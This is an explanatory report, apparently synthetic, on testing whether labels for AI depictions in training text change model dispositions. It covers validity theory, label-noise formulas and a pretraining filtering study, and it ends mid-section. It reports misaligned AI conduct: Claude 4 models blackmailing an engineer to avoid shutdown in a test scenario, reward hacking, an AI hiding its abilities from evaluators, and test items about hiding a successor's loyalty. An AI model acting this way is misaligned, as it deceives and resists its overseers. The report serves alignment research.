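# Testing Whether Labels for AI Depictions in Training Text Track Changes in Model Behaviour

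## AI depictions, their labels and the question to be tested

An AI depiction is a passage that shows or describes how an AI system behaves. Novels, news reports, research papers and forum arguments all contain them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include many AI depictions, and some researchers suspect that these passages influence how the models act. If they are right, a developer might want to remove some of the passages or add more of another sort. Either change requires a labelling scheme, which is a set of categories with rules for assigning documents to them. A scheme might separate stories from factual reports, or AIs that obey their operators from AIs that deceive them.

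Human readers draw such distinctions easily, but a given distinction may not correspond to anything that changes a model. Understanding why takes some knowledge of how training works.

### How text about AI reaches a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in real text. For a text x₁, x₂, …, this means lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where each term is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Training uses the same formula for a sentence from a novel as for one from an incident report.

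Pretraining is the first and by far the longest round of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the full training recipe for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mainly from web crawls. These crawls bring in AI depictions that nobody selected. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of such text. Their examples include fictional AIs and technical papers about systems that scheme or deceive. They searched for relevant documents with a blocklist of terms, which flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. That figure overstates the share of text about misbehaving AIs, because the list covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

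In midtraining, which follows pretraining, the model continues to predict next tokens, but on a smaller and more selected mix of data. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught it to handle long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The same blocklist flagged 7.88% of the data in the midtraining mix of Tice and colleagues.

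Some developers also deliberately add AI depictions at this stage. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a base model, generally before post-training, on documents containing facts, rules or motivations meant to influence its later behaviour. The documents are often synthetic, meaning another language model wrote them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic documents that discuss a model's specification, which is the developer's written statement of how that model should behave.

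Continued pretraining is a short further training run on documents after midtraining. Usage varies here too, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for domain-specific training that makes no effort to preserve the original data mix. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained a base model this way on invented stories in which an AI acts well. They call this synthetic document fine-tuning.

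All of this produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference tuning, it learns to favour the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies and a scoring rule rewards some of them. Text about AI takes a different form in post-training, because every example reply shows an AI's behaviour. For example, Kutasov and colleagues trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice.

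### Self-fulfilling misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that models trained on accounts of misbehaving AIs learn to predict such behaviour from AIs, and then misbehave themselves.

A model can "expect" something without having an inner life. Suppose a text reads "the AI learned that the crew planned to replace it". A model trained on many stories of AI resistance will give a high probability to continuations in which this AI resists too. The developer then casts the model as an AI assistant, through a prompt or post-training. When a situation comes up that post-training did not cover, the model continues the text as text about AIs usually continues. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution over aligned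 and misaligned behaviours from which a base model draws when it plays a given persona.

The hypothesis also requires a model to turn descriptions into behaviour, since a paper that warns of deceptive AI systems may contain no act of deception for the model to copy. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement in training and later applies it in a setting where the statement does not appear.

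Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, set out the hypothesis in his essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2 March 2025), and Tice and colleagues credit him for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already addressed a related concern. It treated language models as predictors and looked for ways to make them predict humans rather than malign AIs. Turner's essay drew on a data-attribution result, which estimated which training documents contributed most to a given output. For an output about self-preservation, the top document featured HAL 9000. In the essay's comments, one reader objected that the second-ranked document suggested the model understood self-preservation without any help from fiction about AI. Another pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking (gaming the measure of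 success instead of doing the task) induced reward hacking.

Turner mostly asked for experiments. He proposed building a dataset and measuring existing models with it, comparing remedies at small scale, and then having a company run the best ones at large scale. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

Researchers at Anthropic have since leaned towards this hypothesis. In a fictional test scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In one check, they renamed the AI in a scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. This fits the hypothesis, since safety training had shaped the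 Claude character in particular and a different name might bring back the older expectations. But the result doesn't show that those expectations came from science fiction, because the model could have learned them from news reports, safety papers or ordinary stories about cornered humans.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is less concerned. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that anything it might write would add very little to the thousands of stories about good and bad AIs that already exist and the millions about good and bad people. That seems a fair answer for a writer deciding whether to publish, but it has little bearing on a developer, who can remove or add a whole category of text at once. The group also recommends cleaning the training data if later experiments show a real effect. A commenter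 on Turner's essay argued instead that a sufficiently capable model would work out deception for itself, whatever the developer had removed. Turner replied that he was concerned that text of the form "AI deceives" might make an AI more likely to deceive, not that it would make the AI aware of deception.

### A small labelling scheme

If the hypothesis is at least partly right, someone still has to decide which text to look for, and "accounts of misbehaving AIs" covers a lot of ground. Consider an invented scheme with five yes/no attributes:

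- **Misaligned conduct:** the AI acts against the intentions of its developers or users.
- **Fiction:** the document tells an invented story.
- **AI as main character:** the AI is at the centre of the events.
- **Reasons narrated:** the text gives the reasons for the AI's choice.
- **Misconduct punished:** the AI's misconduct brings it some bad consequence within the text.

Three invented documents serve as examples to label. In a short story, the navigation AI of a cargo ship learns that the owners plan to replace it and falsifies the fuel readings to keep the ship out of port. It explains its thinking to the reader throughout, and at the end the crew wipes its memory. In a newspaper report, a hospital's scheduling system has concealed missed appointments from the managers. The article is mostly about the patients, does not explain why the system did it, and adds that the hospital still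 uses it. In a blog post, an engineer describes how a coding assistant found a password that would have let it skip a safety review, did not use it, and told her why.

| Attribute | Ship story | Hospital report | Engineer's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned conduct | yes | yes | no |
| Fiction | yes | no | no |
| AI as main character | yes | no | yes |
| Reasons narrated | yes | no | yes |
| Misconduct punished | yes | no | no |

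A filter on misaligned conduct removes the ship story and the hospital report, while a filter on fiction removes only the ship story. A developer who wants more text in which an AI explains itself would choose the ship story and the engineer's post, and so would add a story in which an AI lies to its crew.

Some cases fit awkwardly even in this small scheme. The hospital report gets a "no" for punishment because the misconduct had no consequences, while the engineer's post gets a "no" because there was no misconduct. An AI that does nothing wrong cannot be punished for misconduct, so only 24 of the 32 combinations of labels can occur. The engineer's post also describes a misdeed in some detail, although the assistant declined to commit it. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about well-behaved AIs also describe misconduct that the AI avoids, since they include its reasons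 for avoiding the misaligned alternative. A crude keyword filter might well discard these documents.

### Agreement between annotators and effect on a model

Two careful annotators would probably agree on nearly every cell of the table. Agreement matters because nobody can apply a category consistently if annotators disagree about it, but it only shows how readers classify the text. A developer wants to know, roughly, whether training on one side of a category rather than the other, all else equal, changes what the model tends to do. In ordinary training the model never receives the label. The label only affects which documents go into the training mix, and training then adjusts the parameters in response to the tokens in those documents. For example, anyone who can count would agree on whether a document "contains an odd number of words", but it would be very surprising if selecting documents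 by that attribute made a model more honest.

Work on filtering text for quality offers a precedent. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for building training sets, compared filters by training a model on the text each one kept. Filters that agreed better with human judgements of quality did not produce better models, even when agreement was measured only on the 281 documents where all three annotators gave the same verdict. The best filter favoured documents that resemble instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The model trained on the text it kept scored 41.0 on the benchmark's core tasks, against 35.7 for a filter that used Wikipedia as its example of good text.

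Raters can also agree on labels that prove useful. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), language models that rated documents for educational value ranked them in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was above 0.87, where 1 means an identical order), although some gave consistently higher scores. Training on the better-rated documents then improved benchmark results across 13 languages. Only the training showed that the ratings were useful, since the correlation would have been just as high if the results had not improved. Both works measured capabilities rather than dispositions, meaning a model's tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, so they apply to AI depictions only by analogy.

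### What a developer needs to know

Every category requires annotation. If the blocklist's 9.30% held for a corpus of Olmo 3's size, it would flag about 550 billion tokens, and a person or a program would have to answer five questions about each flagged document. Filtering on the wrong category also removes text the developer could have used. The blocklist of Tice and colleagues removed 46.5 billion of 500 billion tokens, and they filled the gap by repeating documents from the remainder. Some of the text such a filter removes is useful. The hospital report describes a failure that a model might one day help to catch, and one commenter on Turner's essay hoped to use AI systems to align stronger ones, which seems hard if those systems know nothing about how alignment fails. If the category has no effect on dispositions, the developer has annotated and removed all this text without benefit,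 and may have left in text that does affect them.

The scheme may also lack the right attribute altogether. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about a fictional charter of rules. For two of the rules, they replaced the documents that demonstrated compliance with the same amount of text that only described it, and the gain from midtraining shrank for those two rules. None of the five attributes separates demonstrating from describing. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment in which pretraining-style documents broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and a wider misalignment that had followed from reward hacking disappeared. That effect depended on the meaning the text attached to an act, which the scheme doesn't record either.

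Testing any proposed category therefore means answering three questions. Does training on text in the category change a model's dispositions at all, so that a model trained on reports like the hospital's would act differently from one trained on matched reports of a system that behaved well? If so, which dispositions does it change? A model could become more willing to deceive without becoming more resistant to shutdown. And would a coarser or different category work better, such as "about AI at all", which would put all three invented documents under one label?

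## What makes a label category valid

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. Someone who writes a personality test may say it measures anxiety, but nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly and compare it with the score. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct, and a test has construct validity, roughly, if it measures the construct its author has in mind.

A program can count the words in a story, but someone has to judge whether the AI in it acts against its developers' intentions. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extends the principles of validity to such judgements, because he uses "score" for any coding of observed regularities, including qualitative codings and codings of objects. But psychologists disagree about what validity is, and their disagreement matters when a label is accurate but makes no difference to a model.

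### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these laws a nomological network. In their invented example, a psychologist claims that a test measures proneness to anxiety. Students who score high on it sweat more when told they have failed an exam, their fraternity brothers rate them as more tense, and patients in an anxiety state score higher than other patients. The scores barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes it hard to argue that the test measures academic ambition instead. The case for the anxiety interpretation gets stronger as more of these predictions, and more varied ones, come true.

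Messick treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and the ways they use it. He separates evidence that a score means what its users think it means from evidence that it is relevant and useful for a particular purpose. For instance, a test could measure reading skill well but be no help in choosing pilots.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer qualifies because a higher temperature makes the mercury expand. According to Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of the inferences people draw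 from them.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computer systems that score people, such as tools for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It treats validity as a matter of degree and divides it into seven aspects. Measurements should look plausible (face validity) and cover the whole construct (content validity). They should agree with established measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and should not accidentally capture other constructs (discriminant validity). They should predict related properties that were not used to build the measure (predictive validity) and support interesting hypotheses about the construct (hypothesis validity). Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurements.

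### Accurate labels with no effect on the model

A category is inert if annotators apply it correctly but it has no effect on the model. The category "contains an odd number of words" is almost certainly inert.

That label is valid by the definition of Borsboom and colleagues, because the number of words in a document is real and causes the annotator to write "odd" or "even". Their definition concerns the document's effect on the label, whereas the developer wants to know about the document's effect on the model. The definition therefore gives no reason to reject an inert category offered as a description of texts. It does give a reason to reject the stronger claim that the label measures "text that makes models misbehave", because variation in that attribute does not cause the label to vary.

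According to Cronbach and Meehl, whether a label category is valid depends on the theory in which it appears. A literary critic might connect "misaligned conduct" only to other facts about stories, such as how far readers trust the AI in them. The category can be valid in that theory even if such text has no effect on model behaviour. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis adds an effect of such text on the behaviour of models trained on it. If good experiments repeatedly failed to find this effect, the category would lose its validity as part of the hypothesis, but the critic could still use it.

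Messick's distinction between interpretation and use fits the developer's problem best. It is still valid to interpret the label as "this document depicts an AI acting against its users", but using the label to filter training text is not valid, because it has no relevance to that purpose and no utility, which Messick defines as benefits relative to costs.

Jacobs and Wallach's seven aspects of validity divide in a similar way. An inert category can look plausible, cover its construct, agree with other labels for that construct and avoid tracking anything else. But it lacks predictive validity as a guide to a model's dispositions, and Jacobs and Wallach connect predictive validity with a measurement's usefulness rather than its meaning. The category may also have poor consequential validity if a filter built on it removes useful documents such as the hospital report.

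Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three of these accounts as foundations for testing language models and prefers nomological networks. One objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. The same objection applies to a disposition to deceive, but it is much weaker for labels, since a document is fictional or factual whatever goes on inside a model. Freiesleben also mentions a proposal to treat the accounts as complementary, which seems sensible for labels. A developer can ask whether the text causes the label, whether the disposition shows up across several related tests, and whether acting on the label is useful.

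An inert category lacks causal relevance, the power to change a model's dispositions when all else is equal. "All else equal" needs a more exact definition before anyone can test for causal relevance.

### The effect of a category

Let D be a model's score on a test of some disposition. It could be the misalignment rate, which is the share of test items on which the model takes the misaligned action. The effect of category k is then

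Δₖ = E[D after adding k-documents] − E[D after adding matched documents without k].

E is the expected value, the average over many training runs that differ only in their seed (the random starting point of training) and in which documents the researcher happened to draw. A single run of each kind gives only a rough estimate of Δₖ.

Measuring the effect of misaligned conduct in AI stories requires a comparison with matched stories about well-behaved AIs. Suppose a model has a misalignment rate of 20%. Further training on stories about misaligned AIs raises it to 26%, while training on the matched stories instead raises it to 23%. Three of the 6 points are then a topic effect, meaning a change that comes from the text being about AI at all, and the misaligned conduct accounts for the other 3. If the matched stories also raised the rate to 26%, the effect of misaligned conduct would be zero,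 even though adding the stories had changed the model.

Matching has to cover at least length, style, source and density of AI content. Longer documents contain more tokens, so the model trains more on whatever they contain. Next-token prediction teaches a model to continue prose in the same style, so melodramatic prose may make melodramatic answers more likely. Documents from one source, such as a particular forum, share subjects and attitudes unrelated to the category. An article with two sentences about an AI probably teaches less about AIs than a story entirely about one.

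Under the five-attribute scheme, a comparison meant to test one attribute can easily vary the others too. A researcher who wants the effect of fiction might train one model on texts like the ship story and another on texts like the hospital report. Both depict misaligned conduct, but they differ on all four of the other attributes, and the hospital report also contains much less about the AI. If the first model deceives more often, the cause may not be fiction at all and could instead be the reasons the ship's AI gives for lying. Collecting more documents of the same two kinds would not solve this, because novelists can report an AI's thoughts and journalists usually can't. A better comparison would change only the fiction label, by rewriting the hospital report as a short story of the same length that is still mostly about the patients, gives no reasons for the AI's conduct, and ends with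 the system still in use.

Jacobs and Wallach give a well-known example of a failure of discriminant validity. Some American health programmes chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, assuming that costs reflect needs. But costs also reflect access to care. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients one model selected.

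Researchers can also match texts too closely. Messick warns that people disagree about which influences on a score are irrelevant. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is an irrelevant influence on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". Style in fiction can likewise be an irrelevant influence or part of what is being tested. If a researcher removes the dialogue, scenes and suspense from a story to match it to a news report, they may remove most of what makes it fiction.

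Narrating an AI's reasons adds sentences about the AI, so the version without reasons needs other sentences about the AI to keep the density equal, perhaps a description of the ship's computer room. The experiment then estimates the effect of reasons compared with descriptions of hardware, and different filler could give a different result. Researchers therefore need to describe the contents of the comparison documents as carefully as they describe the category.

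### Merging two categories

To save annotation, a developer will want to merge categories that do the same thing. A workable rule is to merge categories j and k if

|Δⱼ(d) − Δₖ(d)| < m(d) for every disposition of interest d,

where m(d) is a margin stated in advance. Cronbach and Meehl discuss an older proposal of this kind, which would let two psychological tests count as one if the new test predicts scores on the old. They accept it only where the tests correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own. The rule for labels can be looser, since the developer only needs the two categories to lead to the same decisions about data. A sensible margin is therefore the smallest difference that would change what the developer filters or adds.

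Two categories should be merged only if their effects are similar on every disposition. Suppose depictions of misaligned conduct raise a deception score by 4 points in fiction and 3.2 points in news, and the margin is 2 points. On this evidence, the developer would merge the two categories. But if the effects on resistance to shutdown were 0.5 and 4.5 points, the difference would be twice the margin, and a developer who had tested only deception would miss it.

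When more than two categories are merged, every pair in the group has to meet the rule. With a margin of 2 points, categories with effects of 0, 1.5 and 3 can't all be merged, because the first and last differ by 3 even though the other two pairs are within the margin. A category whose effect is within the margin of zero on every disposition can be merged with its complement, so the developer can stop labelling it. An estimated difference below the margin isn't enough to justify any of these mergers if the uncertainty around it extends well beyond the margin.

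Before putting misaligned fiction and misaligned news under one label, a developer should compare them directly, as well as comparing each with well-behaved documents of the same genre. If the same-genre comparisons show equal effects, then the AI's conduct matters equally in both genres. But fiction could still shift the model in ways that news does not, however the AI in it behaves.

Any verdict on a label category's validity holds for a particular model, training stage and test. Messick calls it a perennial empirical question whether the meaning of a score carries over to other groups and settings, and the same question applies to the effects of training text. A larger model might apply a described pattern of conduct to its own situation where a smaller one learned only the words. Documents seen early in pretraining are followed by trillions of tokens that can dilute their influence, while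 documents added in midtraining are followed by far fewer. Post-training may then suppress a difference that was obvious in the base model. A multiple-choice question about what an AI should do may also miss a change that appears when the model can run commands on a computer. A claim such as "fiction makes no difference" is therefore incomplete without the model, training stage and test, and a developer who changes any of them has some reason to check again.

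### What labelling errors do to the contrast

So far every document has had the right label. Real annotators make mistakes, and the mistakes shrink the difference that an experiment can observe.

Take two true classes, A and B. Let a be the disposition score after training on documents that all belong to A, and b the score after training on documents that all belong to B. A share pA of the documents labelled A really belong there, and a share pB of the documents labelled B really belong in B. Assume that effects are additive, so that each document contributes the same amount whatever accompanies it. Each labelled set then produces a weighted average:

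- Score after training on the set labelled A: pA·a + (1 − pA)·b
- Score after training on the set labelled B: (1 − pB)·a + pB·b

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed contrast = (pA + pB − 1) × (a − b).

With perfect labels, the factor is 1 and the experiment measures the true gap. With pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.7, the factor is 0.5, so a true gap of 6 points is measured as 3 points. If half of each set is mislabelled, the factor is 0 and the two sets are equivalent mixtures. If more than half of each set is mislabelled, the measured gap has the opposite sign from the true one.

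The shares in the formula describe the labelled sets, so when a category is rare, they can be much worse than the annotator's overall accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents about AI depict misaligned conduct, and a classifier labels 90% of the documents of each kind correctly. It flags 90 of the 100 but also 90 of the other 900, so half of the flagged set is wrong. In the unflagged set, 810 of 820 documents are correct. The factor is therefore 0.5 + 0.99 − 1, or about 0.49, which roughly halves the contrast.

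A researcher who knows the two shares can estimate the true contrast by dividing the observed contrast by the factor. Dividing also increases the uncertainty. If the factor is 0.5, for example, an observed contrast of 3 ± 2 points becomes an estimate of 6 ± 4 points.

The formula assumes that a mislabelled document acts like a typical member of its true class, which is often doubtful. For example, a filter for misaligned conduct might wrongly flag the engineer's post, but because the post describes a misdeed, it could affect a model differently from an ordinary story about a helpful robot. The effects of documents also may not be additive. If a few documents are enough to teach a model a pattern, two impure sets may both contain enough of them, and the contrast between the sets will shrink more than the formula predicts.

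Many developers would use a language model as the annotator. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, separates random errors, which reduce reliability by making repeated judgements inconsistent, from systematic errors, which reduce validity by biasing judgements in one direction. A researcher can find random errors by running the labeller twice, but repetition does not reveal systematic ones. For example, a labeller that marks every mention of HAL 9000 as misaligned conduct would give the same labels each time. Systematic errors can also enlarge a contrast instead of shrinking it. If the labeller mistakes sinister prose for misaligned conduct, the two labelled sets will also differ in style, and the researcher will attribute the effects of style to conduct.

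### Four readings of "no difference"

Suppose two models, one trained on each side of a category, have misalignment rates of 21.0% and 21.4%. At least four explanations are possible.

| Reading | What has happened | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant distinction | Both sides of the category leave the model with the same disposition | Rule out the other three |
| Noisy labels | Each set contains many documents from the other class | Ask careful readers to relabel a sample from both sets |
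| Insensitive test | The disposition changed, but the test items did not register it | Train on documents known to change the disposition and see whether the score moves |
| Too few runs | Chance variation between runs hides a real difference | Repeat both kinds of training with new seeds and look at the spread |

Cronbach and Meehl give three interpretations of a failed prediction, which cover the four readings. The test may not measure the construct (noisy labels), the theory may be wrong (an irrelevant distinction), or the experiment may not have tested the theory properly (an insensitive test or too few runs). They add that a failed prediction by itself does not show which interpretation is correct.

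Several faults can together hide an effect that none of them would hide alone. Suppose labelling errors shrink a true gap of 6 points to 3, and it shrinks again to 1.5 because only half of the test items respond to the change. If repeated runs of the same training differ by 2 points, the researcher will probably miss the gap.

A test on which every model scores 0% cannot show any improvement, however the training differs. To check for an insensitive test, the researcher should use documents with a known effect of about the size they hope to detect, because a test that picks up a 40-point rise in the misalignment rate may still miss a change of 3 points.

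Cronbach and Meehl place the burden of proof on a test when someone wants to use it in practice, and they treat negative evidence as a reason not to use it. For labels, this would mean filtering on a category only after somebody has shown that it has an effect. That seems right when filtering takes a lot of resources and the feared behaviour is mild. A developer worried about a rare but disastrous behaviour could reasonably keep a filter that takes few resources while the evidence remains unclear, as long as nobody treats its use as evidence that the category has an effect.

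### Tests written from the same concepts

Judging a label by its effect on a test score, as this report has so far, can be circular. The people who define "misaligned conduct" usually have particular scenes in mind, such as an AI that lies to avoid replacement. They may then write test items in which an AI learns it will be replaced and has a chance to lie. A model trained on such stories may continue these items the way the stories went. The label then predicts the score because the same idea produced both, and the result is weak evidence of how the model would act elsewhere. The problem gets worse if one language model writes the category definitions, the training documents and the test.

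Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in criminal justice. The COMPAS system, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other systems that do the same, but this agreement would give a false sense of security, because all of these systems miss crimes that don't lead to arrests and count false arrests as crimes.

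The model should be tested on something that the labelling scheme did not supply. Predictive validity requires this, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from ordinary out-of-sample prediction. Fifty more questions about AIs facing replacement would be out of sample, but they would be based on the same idea as the labels. A better held-out test might give the model a programming task and check whether it conceals a failure, or ask it to summarise a document that contains an embarrassing fact about its developer. People who have not seen the categories should write the test items.

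Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how far such predictions can reach. Psychologists derived one scale of a personality questionnaire from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone and among pupils whose classmates rated them least responsible. Because hunting accidents had played no part in building the scale, the result for hunters was stronger evidence for it than success with another group of similar patients would have been. Freiesleben points out that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, while running further benchmarks on the same language model is easy. In a study of training data, training the models usually accounts for most of the expense, so varied tests of this sort add fairly little to it.

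Held-out tests reduce the circularity but don't remove it. Researchers who have never met may still share the same incomplete picture of what a misaligned AI does, and their tests would then miss the same behaviours. An imperfect category can still be a useful starting point. Cronbach and Meehl note that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, then came to trust them more than the feeling because their readings showed more regular patterns, such as stable melting points. A crude category could improve in the same way if a revised version predicted more of a model's behaviour than the original did.

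A revised category needs new evidence. A researcher who finds no effect of "misaligned conduct" might search the results, notice that only the unpunished cases seem to matter, and redraw the category around them. With enough attributes to choose from, some redrawn category will fit the existing runs by chance. Cronbach and Meehl require new data after any such change, which for labels means new training runs and preferably new documents.

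## Pretraining runs that remove or add labelled AI text

The most direct way to measure a category's effect is to train several models from scratch and vary how much text from that category each one receives. Tice and colleagues did this with four models in a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, and they describe it as the first controlled study of self-fulfilling misalignment. Much of what they found supports the hypothesis. However, their filter removed far more than accounts of misbehaving AIs, and one model behaved better than the hypothesis would predict.

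### Four models and two sets of questions

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining covered 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining covered another 50 billion, including 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that familiarised the models with the format of the later test. The four conditions, or arms, differed in their text about AI. The unfiltered arm used the ordinary data, and the filtered arm left out the documents that the blocklist flagged. The other two arms added synthetic documents to the ordinary data, making up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. These documents showed AIs taking misaligned actions in one arm and aligned actions in the other.

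Each of the test's 4,174 questions describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor adopt the developers' official goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from passages of AI safety writing, with instructions to make the misaligned action look useful to the AI. The prompt told each base model that it was an AI. The misalignment rate is an average over eight versions of the prompt, which combine four layouts with both orders of the two actions.

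The questions are divided into an Articles split, with 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, and a Textbook split, with 1,503 questions based on ten chapters of an AI safety textbook. Language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents per Articles question in which an AI takes the misaligned action, and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. Tice and colleagues generated no documents from the Textbook questions, to test whether any effect extends beyond the scenarios in the synthetic text.

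Before post-training, the models had these misalignment rates:

| Arm | Articles | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model was near chance on the Articles questions. The 51% in the misaligned arm is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have learned to predict misconduct from AIs about half the time, or it may have learned no clear prediction either way. The test can register higher rates, since models that received misaligned text only late in training reached 67% and 74%. The rise from 45% to 51% did not appear on the Textbook questions, but the drop from adding aligned text was almost as large there (34 points) as on the Articles questions (36 points).

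### What the blocklist removed

The difference between the unfiltered and filtered arms shows the effect of all the text the blocklist removed, which covers much more than misaligned conduct. Some of the list's 685 terms were enough to remove a document on their own, including fictional characters such as Skynet, but also AI companies, AI safety organisations and 151 general terms such as "large language models". Other terms worked only in combination. A document containing a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", was removed if it also contained a negative or risk-related term. Those terms included "kills" and "deceives", but also "goals" and "consciousness".

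Tice and colleagues deliberately made the list broad. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 concerned misaligned AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and designed the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The list also flagged documents in which no AI misbehaves. One reports on a public meeting about military uses of AI and mentions a robot that looks for land mines. Another is the transcript of a podcast that mostly advertises a networking course, but whose guest remarks that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The list would also remove the engineer's post from the earlier example if the post mentioned large language models even once.

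The filter therefore tests the effect of AI as a topic more than the effect of how AIs are shown behaving. Filtering had a substantial effect, 14 points on the Articles questions and 18 on the Textbook questions, which fits the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. But the filtered model also saw few accounts of AIs doing anything, good or bad. When prompted as an AI, it may have had little to draw on except general norms of decent behaviour. None of the arms removed only the misaligned depictions and kept the rest of the text about AI, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

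If the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first, that could explain only a small part of the gap. This tendency pushes a score towards 50%, because the misaligned option comes first in half of the prompts. With most prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A model would reach 60% if it always picked the first option on a fifth of the questions and had no such bias on the rest. If its misalignment rate on the rest was 43%, its overall score would be about 45%, so the tendency would account for less than 2 of the 14 points.

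### Changing the conduct and keeping the topic

Only the two synthetic arms vary the depicted conduct while keeping the topic roughly constant. For both sets of documents, the writing model received the same instructions to describe an AI in a given situation, explain why it took one action and rejected the other, and relate the choice to the AI's preferences. The sets differed in which action the AI took. The models trained on them were 42 points apart on the Articles questions and 34 points apart on the Textbook questions, so conduct made a much larger difference than filtering did.

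Some of these documents are also mislabelled. In a lecture transcript labelled "aligned", an AI has already copied itself to outside servers and turns down a foreign government's offer of computing power, partly to protect its own autonomy. In a thriller with the same label, an AI that has escaped human oversight gives up its plans for conquest and decides to reflect on its values, but doesn't hand back control. A careful annotator might reject both labels. Such errors probably shrink the measured gap.

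The two sets aren't perfectly matched either. One "misaligned" textbook chapter, about an AI that hides its abilities from evaluators, opens with a disclaimer that it doesn't aim to endorse deception. In a "misaligned" film summary, the AI conceals part of its reasoning because it thinks it can do more good if it keeps running. Models trained on documents like these might learn from the warnings and good intentions as well as from the misaligned conduct.

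It is also odd that aligned text lowered the misalignment rate by 36 points when misaligned text raised it by only 6. Perhaps the ordinary web data already contained so many misbehaving AIs that a further 1% added little. Or perhaps both kinds of synthetic text had some effect in common. Call this shared effect s, and suppose that misaligned conduct adds an amount c and aligned conduct subtracts the same amount. For the Articles questions, the changes from the unfiltered arm are

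s + c = 6.1 (misaligned text)

s − c = −35.5 (aligned text)

which gives s ≈ −15 and c ≈ 21. On this assumption, synthetic documents about AI dilemmas lower the misalignment rate by about 15 points whatever the AI in them does. That would be a topic effect, and it would run in the opposite direction from the effect of natural text about AI. It isn't absurd, since both sets of documents describe the two options and the reasons for and against them, and a model that has read many such discussions may find it easier to tell the options apart. But nothing in the experiment shows that the two kinds of conduct have equal and opposite effects. An extra arm with synthetic documents about AIs in neutral situations would help to settle the matter.

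### Post-training and the reversal

All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning on more than 250,000 pairs of replies. Tice and colleagues tested the results with several system prompts, which are general instructions that come before a conversation. These are the misalignment rates on the Articles questions:

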